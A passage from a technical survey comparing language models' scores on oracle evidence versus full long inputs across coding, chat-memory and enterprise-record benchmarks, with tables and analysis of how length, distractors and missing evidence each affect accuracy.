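Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeBench*, removed missing files from the comparison. Their repair test, LongSWE-Bench, always supplies the files that the human fix changed and adds random files from the same repository until the input reaches the desired length. It has 100 issues at each of six lengths, from 32,000 to one million tokens. Four of the results, in percentages of issues resolved:

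| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 26 points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score declined only beyond 256,000. Missing files cannot explain these drops, because the inputs included the files needed for the repair. However, the drops don't show how much worse the models did than they would have with only the right files, because that condition was not tested. Even the shortest inputs contained about eight files on average.

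The issues also changed with input length. The repository counts at the six lengths add up to 61, the total for the whole test, so each length apparently had its own set of repositories. Large repositories may contain harder issues. Putting the same issue into inputs of every length would better test the effect of added files.

Rando and colleagues always included the right files so that retrieval mistakes wouldn't affect the model's results. They chose the other files at random because BM25 would favour code that resembles the issue, and they considered such code a biased sample of a large codebase. Random selection also lets a tester build several inputs from one issue.

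Random distractor files probably make the test easier than files picked by BM25 would. A random file often covers an unrelated part of the program, whereas BM25 picks files that share the issue's vocabulary and so may look like the place to make the fix. Levy and colleagues saw a similar difference with Wikipedia passages. The difference may be smaller in code, because files from one repository share names and conventions, and a BM25 file that needs no change can still contain a definition that helps with the repair.

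In a small trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Rando and colleagues tested whether the share of resolved issues changed with input length. The p-value was 0.005 with random files and 0.025 with BM25 files, so only the result for random files met their threshold of 0.01. This does not settle which kind of file makes the task harder, because a p-value does not measure difficulty and two results on either side of a threshold may not differ reliably from each other.

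The other half of LongCodeBench consists of multiple-choice questions about a whole repository, with no selection of files. GPT-4.1 answered 72.6% correctly at 32,000 tokens and 80.0% at one million, although it resolved only 1–2% of the repair issues at any length. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 70.2% at 512,000 tokens to 40.0% at one million. As with the repair issues, the questions came from different repositories at each length.

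### SWE-Opt: making code faster

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) used oracle and BM25 inputs for a different task, in which the model must make a function run faster or use less memory without changing what it does. The 102 cases come from three Python data libraries. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the patch applied and all the relevant tests passed.

| Model | Oracle files | BM25 files | Oracle gap |
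|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4 | 68.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 55.9 | 39.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 50.0 | 57.8 | −7.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23.5 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Five of the six models did worse with BM25 files than with oracle files. Gemini 3.1 Flash did better by eight cases, and its rank rose from fourth with oracle files to second with BM25 files.

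Sarıkayak and colleagues do not report how often BM25 found the right files, so the gaps again combine the effects of distraction and missing evidence. Patches that could not be applied are a clue to missing files, because a model had to copy some of a file's existing lines exactly to edit it, which is difficult without having seen them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches applied in 90.2% of cases with oracle files and 70.6% with BM25 files. Among those that applied, about 80% passed the tests in both conditions. GLM-5.1's passing rate among applied patches was slightly higher with BM25 files. For these two models, nearly all the loss came from patches that could not be applied, as one would expect if files were missing.

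This task aims to make code faster, but a patch can pass the tests without doing so. Measurable changes in speed were rare and did not consistently favour the oracle files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced them in 2.0% of cases with oracle files and 12.7% with BM25 files. GPT-5.2 produced them in 3.9% of cases with oracle files and none with BM25 files, and its changes made the code slower on average. The human fixes brought a measurable speed-up in 93.1% of cases. On this harder measure, the models' main problem was finding an improvement, even when they had the right files.

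### Agents that search the repository

The SWE-bench models of 2023 read one prepared input and wrote one patch. Current coding agents search the repository, open files and run commands before they submit a fix, so a BM25 input is at most a starting point for them. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes newer benchmarks that require longer exploration. The gap between BM25 and oracle inputs still measures how much a single-attempt system depends on its retriever, but it does not predict well how an agent will perform.

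An agent that starts without any files can do better than a model given the oracle files. Sarıkayak and colleagues gave three models up to 50 steps in the repository and no files to start with. GPT-5.2 passed the tests in 85.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 84.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash in 94.1%. Each model scored higher than it did with oracle files, but better searching may not be the reason, because the agents could also run code and revise their patches.

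*RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened an average of 2.15 files in the SWE-bench Verified issues it resolved, and only one file in 53.8% of them. In these cases, the agent's own search produced something close to an oracle input. However, these figures exclude the issues GPT-5 failed to resolve, where it may have opened many irrelevant files or never found the right one.

When Adkins and Trapaidze let an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 open any file, their two ways of choosing snippets no longer made a detectable difference. The agent resolved 65.9% of the issues with one snippet per file and 64.5% with several. *DeepDiscovery* (2026) made a more thorough change by replacing the part of an agent that gathers its initial context. Adkins and Trapaidze report that the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved rose from 70.4% to 78.6%. Being able to open more files may make up for badly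 chosen snippets, but an agent can still benefit from better initial context.

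## Chat histories and company records: the relevant parts alone and the whole record

Like a coding agent, a chat assistant that remembers its user may have to search a long record for a small piece of information. The answer to a question may be in one remark made months ago, among dozens of conversations about other things. The simplest kind of memory puts the whole history into the context every time. Several tests compare this with supplying only the relevant conversations.

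### LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, such as whether the user started the tomato or the marigold seeds first. The conversations are mostly simulated, and the user reveals the evidence in passing. For example, a user might mention having just bought a car while asking for help with insurance.

The standard history, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens in roughly 50 conversations, or sessions. A longer version, LongMemEval-M, has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. The oracle input contains only the sessions with evidence. *MoM* (2026) reports an average of 1.9 such sessions out of 47.7.

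There are seven types of question. Three concern a single session and ask for something the user said, something the assistant said, or advice that fits the user's preferences. The others require a model to combine several sessions, reason about dates, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, or recognise that the history does not contain the answer. GPT-4o graded the responses and agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. These are the 2024 scores, in percentages of correct answers:

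| Model | Evidence sessions only | Full history | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 60.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 45.4 | 25.6 |
| Phi-3 14B | 70.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 66.0 | 34.2 | 31.8 |

The 70B Llama model beat the 8B one by three points on the evidence sessions alone and trailed it by 12 on the full history. A different prompt, which told the models to extract the relevant information before answering, widened both gaps. It raised the 70B model's evidence-only score to 84.8% but lowered its full-history score to 28.6%, while the 8B model scored 71.0% and 42.0%. Someone who used evidence-only scores to choose between these models, or between these prompts for the 70B model, would have picked the worse option for long histories.

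Wu and colleagues took half of the added sessions from public chat collections and simulated the other half around other parts of a user's life, avoiding anything that contradicted the evidence. Most of this text should be easier to dismiss than hard negatives, so length may account for much of the gap. The small model Llama 3.2 3B fell from 52.2% on the evidence sessions to 0.8% on the full history, yet it scored 46.6% when a retriever picked out parts of the same history. The near-zero score suggests that the model could not handle such a long input, but the test has no version with neutral padding to confirm this.

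The gap also depends on the type of question. *Chain-of-Memory* reports scores for two models on about 300 tokens of evidence and on the full history:

| Question type | GPT-4o-mini, evidence | GPT-4o-mini, full | Qwen3-32B, evidence | Qwen3-32B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 83.33 | 68.59 | 89.74 | 73.72 |
| Several sessions | 82.71 | 39.85 | 81.20 | 41.35 |
| Dates | 69.17 | 44.36 | 70.68 | 38.35 |
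| Changed facts | 88.46 | 76.92 | 85.90 | 70.51 |
| All | 80.20 | 55.80 | 81.80 | 55.20 |

Both models lost about 40 points on questions that require combining several sessions, compared with about 15 on questions about one session. Missing one relevant session can make a count or comparison wrong. The average over all questions therefore understates the gap for people who mainly want an assistant to add things up over time.

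### Chroma's focused prompts

In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber ran a similar comparison on more models. They work at Chroma, which develops retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble. They took the LongMemEval-S questions that involve several sessions, dates or changed facts, and removed 38 that were ambiguous or unanswerable. For each of the remaining 306 questions, they compared the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, with a "focused" prompt of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts.

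Every model, including those from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, did clearly better when given only the relevant parts than when given the whole record. Reasoning at length before answering improved scores on both inputs but did not eliminate the difference.

The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. Such a reply counts as an error, as a wrong number would, but it is less likely to mislead the user. Hong and colleagues had removed the unanswerable questions, so declining was never the correct response. Their results are good evidence that the full history made correct answers less common, but they don't show that the Claude models were the most likely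 to give false ones.

### Scores from 2026

Full-history scores have risen a great deal since 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.20% in *Chain-of-Memory*, so its oracle gap could be at most 10.8 points, even with a perfect score on the evidence alone. In *ContextFact* (November 2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.20% on the full history, which limits its gap to 16.8 points. The two papers used different models as judges, so small differences between their scores mean little.

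*ContextFact* also describes a memory system that extracts facts from the conversations and selects the ones relevant to each question. Given an average of 2,854 selected tokens instead of 103,726, Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.00%. Its score rose by 20 points on questions about preferences, 11 on questions about dates and 8 on questions that combine sessions, but only 2.6 on questions about facts that had changed. With a simpler retriever, the overall score fell to 49.00%, mainly because of questions that depend on dates or several sessions.

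The highest LongMemEval scores may not show how well a model handles a full chat history. *FluctlightDB* (2026) reports 487 correct answers out of 500 on LongMemEval-S, but its system gave the model the gold sessions for the harder types of question. That result is closer to an oracle score than to a full-history score. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with Qwen 3.8 27B, using up to 24,000 tokens of selected text and a judge that could consult the original history.

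*MemStrata* also tested the same system on LongMemEval-M, where the histories were over ten times longer, but kept the same limit on the selected text. The number of correct answers to questions about what the user or assistant said in a single session hardly changed (122 and 123). Most of the drop came from questions about dates and questions that combine sessions. Since the model was not reading a longer input, the longer history must have reduced accuracy by affecting which text was selected.

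Sonar (2026), in *LSREP*, found a small gap when a retriever selected which parts of the history the model read. Accuracy was 72.8% when the retriever could search only the evidence sessions and 69.5% when it searched the full history. The retriever had presumably removed most of the noise before the model read anything.

*MemOps* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using conversations in which facts are added and revised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.6% when the pieces of evidence were adjacent and 79.0% in the long version, while GPT-4o scored 85.0% and 79.4%, so Claude's lead of almost seven points disappeared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with the long version, so even on one test the size and direction of the gap can vary by model.

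### CoRA-Bench: selecting text before the model reads it

*CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, November 2026) tested several programs that select or shorten text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the questions, with extended reasoning turned off. As well as LongMemEval, the tests used BABILong, which hides short facts in long books and had inputs of 218,000 to 254,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the selected text was limited to 32,000 tokens.

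| What the model read | LongMemEval | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 10.27 | 15.00 |
| Full text | 63.20 | 31.13 |
| Chunks chosen by an embedding retriever | 71.13 | 30.27 |
| Chunks chosen by BM25 | 68.13 | 46.20 |
| Sentences chosen by Provence, a pruning program | 66.60 | 48.13 |
| Beginning and end of the text | 25.27 | 21.40 |

The embedding retriever, which Pardawala and colleagues call dense retrieval, improved the LongMemEval score by almost eight points. BM25 improved the BABILong score by 15. These gains are only indirect evidence of an oracle gap, because nobody ran the model on the evidence alone. The oracle gap has two parts:

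oracle gap = (oracle − selected) + (selected − full)

CoRA-Bench measures only the second part. The first part is usually positive, because the selected text can lack some evidence and still contains many distractors. At 32,000 tokens, the selected text is about 100 times as long as Chroma's focused prompts. But the first part is not guaranteed to be positive, since Xia found that a model can do better on retrieved passages than on gold ones. If it is positive on LongMemEval, the full oracle gap there is larger than eight points.

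When a selector doesn't improve scores, this is much weaker evidence that there is no gap between evidence-only and full-text performance. On BABILong, the embedding retriever scored about the same as the full text, but it kept only 32.9% of the supporting facts, compared with 83.8% for BM25. Removing distractors may have helped as much as losing evidence hurt.

When Pardawala and colleagues raised BM25's limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of supporting facts in the selected text rose from 83.8% to 92.1%, but accuracy fell from 46.20% to 39.47%. Claude 2 also did worse on SWE-bench with longer BM25 inputs, even though they contained more of the evidence. Neither result shows whether the added length or the added content caused the drop.

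Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model, and the full text may lower a stronger model's scores less. Selection also did not help on every dataset. On 75 questions about financial reports, BM25 and the embedding retriever each scored 69.33% at the 32,000-token limit, compared with 72.44% for the full text, but a difference this small is inconclusive with so few questions.

### HERB: the records of an invented company

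In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a test called HERB from the records of an imaginary software company. The company has 530 employees and 30 products, and its records contain 39,190 items, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and proposed code changes. For one kind of question, a model must find the customer with the most unresolved bugs in a product. It has to collect the reported bugs, remove those that engineers have fixed, and put back any that customers have reopened.

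The distractors resemble the noise in a real company. Products change names, several teams plan the same product but only one builds it, and engineers discuss similar bugs in other companies' software. Many of these distractors would qualify as hard negatives.

Choubey and colleagues tested each model with only the exact evidence and with all the records about the relevant product, which were about 16 times as long. They also let the model search for evidence, either in that product's records or in the whole company's. Each score is an average from 0 to 100 across four types of question, three graded by F1 and one rated by GPT-4o. The table shows five of the eight models.

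| Model | Exact evidence | All product records | Search in product records | Search in company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.76 | 76.55 | 41.86 | 25.41 |
| o4-mini | 80.00 | 57.79 | 37.20 | 28.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.92 | 58.66 | 34.81 | 18.95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.07 | 18.20 | 35.27 | 25.32 |
| GPT-4o | 61.73 | 38.84 | 43.41 | 32.96 |

The oracle gap between the first two columns ranges from nine points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 52 for Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini lost another 35 points when it had to search the product records instead of reading all of them. Llama 3.1 405B did better when it searched, probably because it had much less to read.

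GPT-4o scored lowest of the eight models when given the exact evidence and highest in both search conditions. Scores on the exact evidence would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a search system, where skill at searching also matters.

No model got a full score, even when given exactly the right evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, fell 14 points short in that condition and lost another nine when it had to read all the product records. Noise is a serious obstacle in this test, but removing every distractor would have fixed less than half of that model's total shortfall.

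Choubey and colleagues examined 50 questions on which Gemini scored zero despite having the evidence. Gemini reasoned wrongly on 32, overlooked part of the evidence on 16 and failed to answer two. A common mistake was to assume that people discussing an earlier release had worked on it. When asked about active bugs, Gemini sometimes counted only those that customers had reopened and left out those that nobody had fixed.

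One type of question can also remain much harder than the rest even when a model is given the exact evidence. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were given the evidence and each scored at least 86% on five types of question, but only 60.00% and 54.33% on a sixth.

### Missing answers and outdated facts

An oracle input usually implies that the record contains an answer, whereas in real use a model would have to work out whether it does. HERB includes 699 questions that its records cannot answer, but the oracle scores exclude them because there is no exact evidence to supply. GPT-4o recognised 88.70% of these questions as unanswerable when it had no documents, 28.76% when it had passages from an embedding retriever, and 59.94% when it had all the product records. On-topic text seems to make a model more likely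 to answer even when the text doesn't contain the answer.

LongMemEval keeps its 30 unanswerable questions in the oracle setting, but they are easier there. A model has to check only a few sessions to see that the information is missing, compared with about 50 in the full history. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), which tests memory of an agent's past work, leaves such questions out of its oracle comparison.

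Deciding whether a fact is still current raises a similar difficulty. For questions about changed facts, the LongMemEval evidence includes both the old and the new statement, so a model given only the evidence still has to choose between them, but it can safely assume that the later one is current. In a full record, a later session might have changed the fact again. LongMemEval rarely tests this even with the full history, because the added sessions do not contradict the evidence. This may be why its questions about changed facts show some of the smallest gaps between evidence-only and full-history scores.

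In *MemDerive*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which outdated records are common. One example asks how many of an employee's business trips went outside her home country. In March she books a hotel abroad for one trip, but in July she cancels the booking and books a hotel at home. The supporting records leave out the March booking, so a model that reads only those records never has to reject it. A model also cannot justify a total without a record confirming that the list of trips is complete. Across 1,503 questions, the same model answered 96.01% correctly when given the supporting records, 79.84% when given the whole history and 58.28% when given records chosen by BM25.

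## Padding that adds length but no competing information

A full chat history is both longer and noisier than the few conversations that contain the evidence, so either difference could lower a model's score. Researchers isolate the effect of length by taking a short text that a model can already handle and padding it with material that contains no competing answer.

### Reasoning problems padded to 3,000 tokens

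In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote 300 true-or-false problems that each depend on two facts. In one, Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model must decide whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The people are fictional, so a model cannot know the answer from training. Each fact opens a paragraph of about 125 tokens that adds no other information. The shortest inputs were therefore about 250 tokens long, and padding lengthened them in steps to 3,000. The padding was copies of the two paragraphs, paragraphs from other problems of the same type, or extracts from books.

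The five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, were current in early 2024. Their average accuracy fell from 92% on the shortest inputs to 68% at 3,000 tokens, far below their maximum input length. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' margin over guessing shrank from 42 points to 18. Accuracy was already falling beyond 500 tokens, even when the two key paragraphs were adjacent. Most models did worse still when padding separated the paragraphs.

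Accuracy also fell when the padding consisted only of copies of the key paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than with irrelevant text. Every part of these inputs was relevant, so the models didn't have to search for the evidence. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, but a text that repeats the same two paragraphs a dozen times is very unusual.

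Repetition can improve results. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving a model the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. The models came from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families and answered without reasoning first. With a second copy, a model can process each part of the prompt in light of the whole prompt, not only the text before it. However, the experiment only doubled the input and repeated the question as well as the evidence.

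Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg were surprised to find that book extracts hurt most models more than paragraphs from similar problems did. *More Documents, Same Length* used Wikipedia passages and found that models ignored unrelated text more easily than related text. The paragraphs from similar problems may have done little harm because they never mentioned the people or places in the question, so they could not suggest a wrong answer.

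Longer inputs also led to more replies that were neither "true" nor "false". When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models wrote out fewer of the key facts as the input grew, and replies that left out a fact were more often wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from failing to find the evidence rather than failing to reason with it.

### Models that can recite the evidence but not use it

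Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two problems. They split short tasks into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler between them. One task was to add three numbers from a list of 50. The others came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (the multiple-choice exam) and HumanEval (writing short Python functions).

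Du and colleagues first padded the problems with essays by the investor Paul Graham. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, solve the problems and, in separate runs, recite the evidence and the question word for word. They counted any difference as a failed recitation. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama recited 97.0% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral could recite 99% of the addition problems but solved only 2% of them, down from 68%.

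However, Mistral recited only 68.5% of the MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, so it may have lost some of the evidence. Even a model that can copy a text on request may not use it when asked only for the answer.

Du and colleagues summarise the accuracy drops as 13.9% to 85%, meaning percentage points. Their detailed results include smaller drops, such as 12.3 points for Llama on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens.

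To make the padding less distracting, they then replaced the essays with blank space. In another version, they put the blank space first so that the evidence was right next to the question. They also tried masking, which hides the added tokens from the model but keeps the evidence and question as far apart as before. The table shows how many points accuracy changed with 30,000 added tokens.

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between | Blank space between | Blank space in front | Masked tokens between |
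|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, addition | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, addition | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
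| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Blank space between the evidence and the question lowered scores by 7 to 48 points. The average loss was 24 points, compared with 41 for the essays. If blank space counts as neutral padding, length explains a little under 60% of the loss on essay inputs, and the content of the essays explains the rest. Moving the blank space to the front, which put the evidence next to the question, reduced the average loss to 14 points. About ten of the 24 points therefore came from the distance between the evidence and the question.

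Small differences in the table mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Mistral's GSM8K score without padding was 70.6% in one set of runs and 64.2% in another. Padding with blank space may also overstate the effect of adding ordinary text, since blank space hurt performance far more than neutral text did in Liu's MMLU test.

In one failure from the paper, the problem sets x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 equal to x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 was 100, then wrote that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

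Larger closed models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every addition problem. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. These models sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so there is no check that they could find all the evidence.

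The Claude results are harder to interpret. The model lost 6.0 points on GSM8K but 67.6 on MMLU, where it fell to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that many replies were not in the required form, which would be a different failure from choosing the wrong option. The paper also reports the same scores for Claude on addition as on HumanEval at every length, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

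### What masking rules out

Masking works on attention, the process by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The model gives every visible token a score, s, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of the evidence = e^(s of the evidence) / (e^(s of the evidence) + the sum of e^s over all other tokens)

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 12 and 30,000 padding tokens each score 0. The evidence keeps 84% of the attention. With no padding, a single rival token that also scored 12 would cut that share to 50%. Neutral text can dilute attention, but it takes a lot of neutral text to do as much harm as one high-scoring rival.

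Masking removes the padding from the attention calculation, so the padding cannot distract the model or dilute its attention. The masked tokens affect only the position numbers. Du and colleagues still measured losses of 7.9 to 50 points at 30,000 tokens, and concluded that length hurts performance even without distraction.

Liu disputes this reading. In the secret-code task, about 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy when visible, but masking the same text cut it to 48–54%. If masking measured the harm caused by length, visible text should have been at least as harmful. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a long jump in position numbers that never occurs in training. On this view, the masked results show how models react to unfamiliar input and are weak evidence of how they handle ordinary long inputs.

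Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, this share explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while length explained only 2–8%.

The objection is strong for lookup tasks but weaker for reasoning, because the secret-code task only requires copying a number. Liu reproduced the harm from masking on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 7,500 or more masked tokens. Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens, so its effect at 30,000 is unknown. The losses with blank space before the evidence better support a length effect on reasoning, because there is no jump in position numbers between the evidence and the question.

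### Reciting first, then answering

If length hurts models that can still find the evidence, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the relevant text, then repeated the question in a new request with only the recited text. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K with essays as padding.

| Added tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
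| Answering directly | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Reciting first | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

Reciting first nearly doubled accuracy on the longest inputs. It also added almost six points on inputs without padding, so part of the benefit is unrelated to length. And because the padding was essays, the second request removed distraction as well as length.

The method helped GPT-4o less. Du and colleagues tried it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark that mixes the necessary documents with others. The largest gain was four points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. The easier task showed no gain at 128,000 tokens. Reciting first can also fail if the model leaves out something it needs, which is more likely when the evidence is scattered through a real document than when it forms one block at the start.

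### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and input length seems to affect how long they keep checking their work. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each problem. The plays are strictly a random distractor rather than neutral padding, but very easy to recognise as irrelevant. The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

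| Model | Mathematics alone | After Shakespeare | Science alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 |

The average loss was just under six points on each set, but the models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost nothing on the science questions, whereas gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, lost almost 21 points. When 30 of the mathematics problems were attempted 50 times each, the losses were mostly on problems of medium or high difficulty. A test of easy questions could therefore miss the effect.

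Every model's reasoning was shorter after the plays. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 11,900 tokens of reasoning instead of 24,200. The models rarely seemed confused about what to do. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point, when a model usually checks its answer, was 36% shorter.

Rodionov and colleagues then took finished reasoning from the Shakespeare runs and added an instruction to check everything again. With the plays still in the input, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the plays removed, it rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it had scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less, reaching 69.3% compared with its original 74.5%. The starting reasoning was the same with and without the plays, so the irrelevant text must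 have made the extra checking less effective.

The subject of the added text made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% and gpt-oss-120b 63.5%, almost the same as with the plays. This is consistent with length causing the harm, but some of the harm may come from the mere presence of unrelated text before the question, since even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier problems.

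Other recent tests found that padding did little or no harm. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models to process many short items and combine the results, for example by counting the positive reviews in a list. Adding repeated sentences such as "The grass is green" to each item raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates stayed broadly similar for the same number of items, even though padding made a 100-item list about 19,000 tokens longer. Adding more items did far more harm, and no model succeeded in more than 40% of tests with 1,000 items or more. The padding experiment covered open models and cheaper closed ones, and did not include extremely long inputs.

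*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) also found that length did not limit every model's performance. Its padding brought inputs to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Some models' performance depended on the kind of padding and dropped especially sharply with English text.

### Padding with relevant text

Extra relevant text can raise scores when an input also contains distractors, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the biomedical questions used by Bianchi and colleagues. Their study covered eleven models and more than 150,000 runs, and other models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both scored 100% on the biomedical questions without distractors. With distractors, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77% with the short gold text to 98% with the long one, and Llama's rose from 74% to 92%. GPT-4o's oracle gap was therefore 23 points with the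 short text and two points with the long one, although the questions and distractors were the same.

The position of the gold text also mattered less when the text was longer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the short gold text came at the start of the input and 33% when it came near the end. With the long gold text, the scores were 84% and 65%. Longer gold text kept its advantage when Bianchi and colleagues increased the distracting text in mathematics problems from about 25,000 to 75,000 tokens.

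One proposed explanation is that a longer relevant passage attracts more attention. It may also supply useful information, such as further steps in a mathematical argument. This second explanation is less likely for the biomedical questions, because Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer nearly all of them from the short text alone.

Padding a benchmark with relevant text can therefore make the evidence easier to find, but the added length can also make the evidence harder to use. Suppose that longer gold passages add eight points to a model's score and the extra length takes away five. The score rises by three, and a tester might wrongly conclude that length does no harm. The benchmark would also poorly predict how the model handles a chat history in which the evidence is one passing remark, since such a short remark wouldn't provide the eight-point gain.

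### How much of an oracle gap is due to length

For small open models from 2023 and 2024, length could explain an entire oracle gap when the input is long enough. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26 points lower on LongMemEval's full chat histories than on the evidence alone, and it lost up to 48 points from only 30,000 tokens of blank space. Length is less likely to explain the 17 points the same model lost in *Bactrainus* when the evidence was among ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Those inputs were much shorter than 3,750 tokens, and even that much blank space lowered its score by between 0.4 and 11.5 points.

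GPT-4o lost 26 points on LongMemEval's full histories, but no more than seven when the padding was 30,000 tokens of blank space. The comparison is rough because the histories are almost four times as long as the blank padding and the tasks differ, but distraction probably accounts for much of the 26-point loss. Experiments that filter misleading passages out of the input also suggest that length has some effect.

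Most of the reasoning models that Rodionov and colleagues tested lost zero to seven points after 64,000 tokens of irrelevant text. If one of those models showed a much larger drop on inputs of similar length, the drop would probably have another cause, such as hard negatives or missing evidence. This inference would not hold for gpt-oss-120b, because it lost 10 points on one set of questions and 21 on the other.

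## Raising the share of misleading passages at a fixed length

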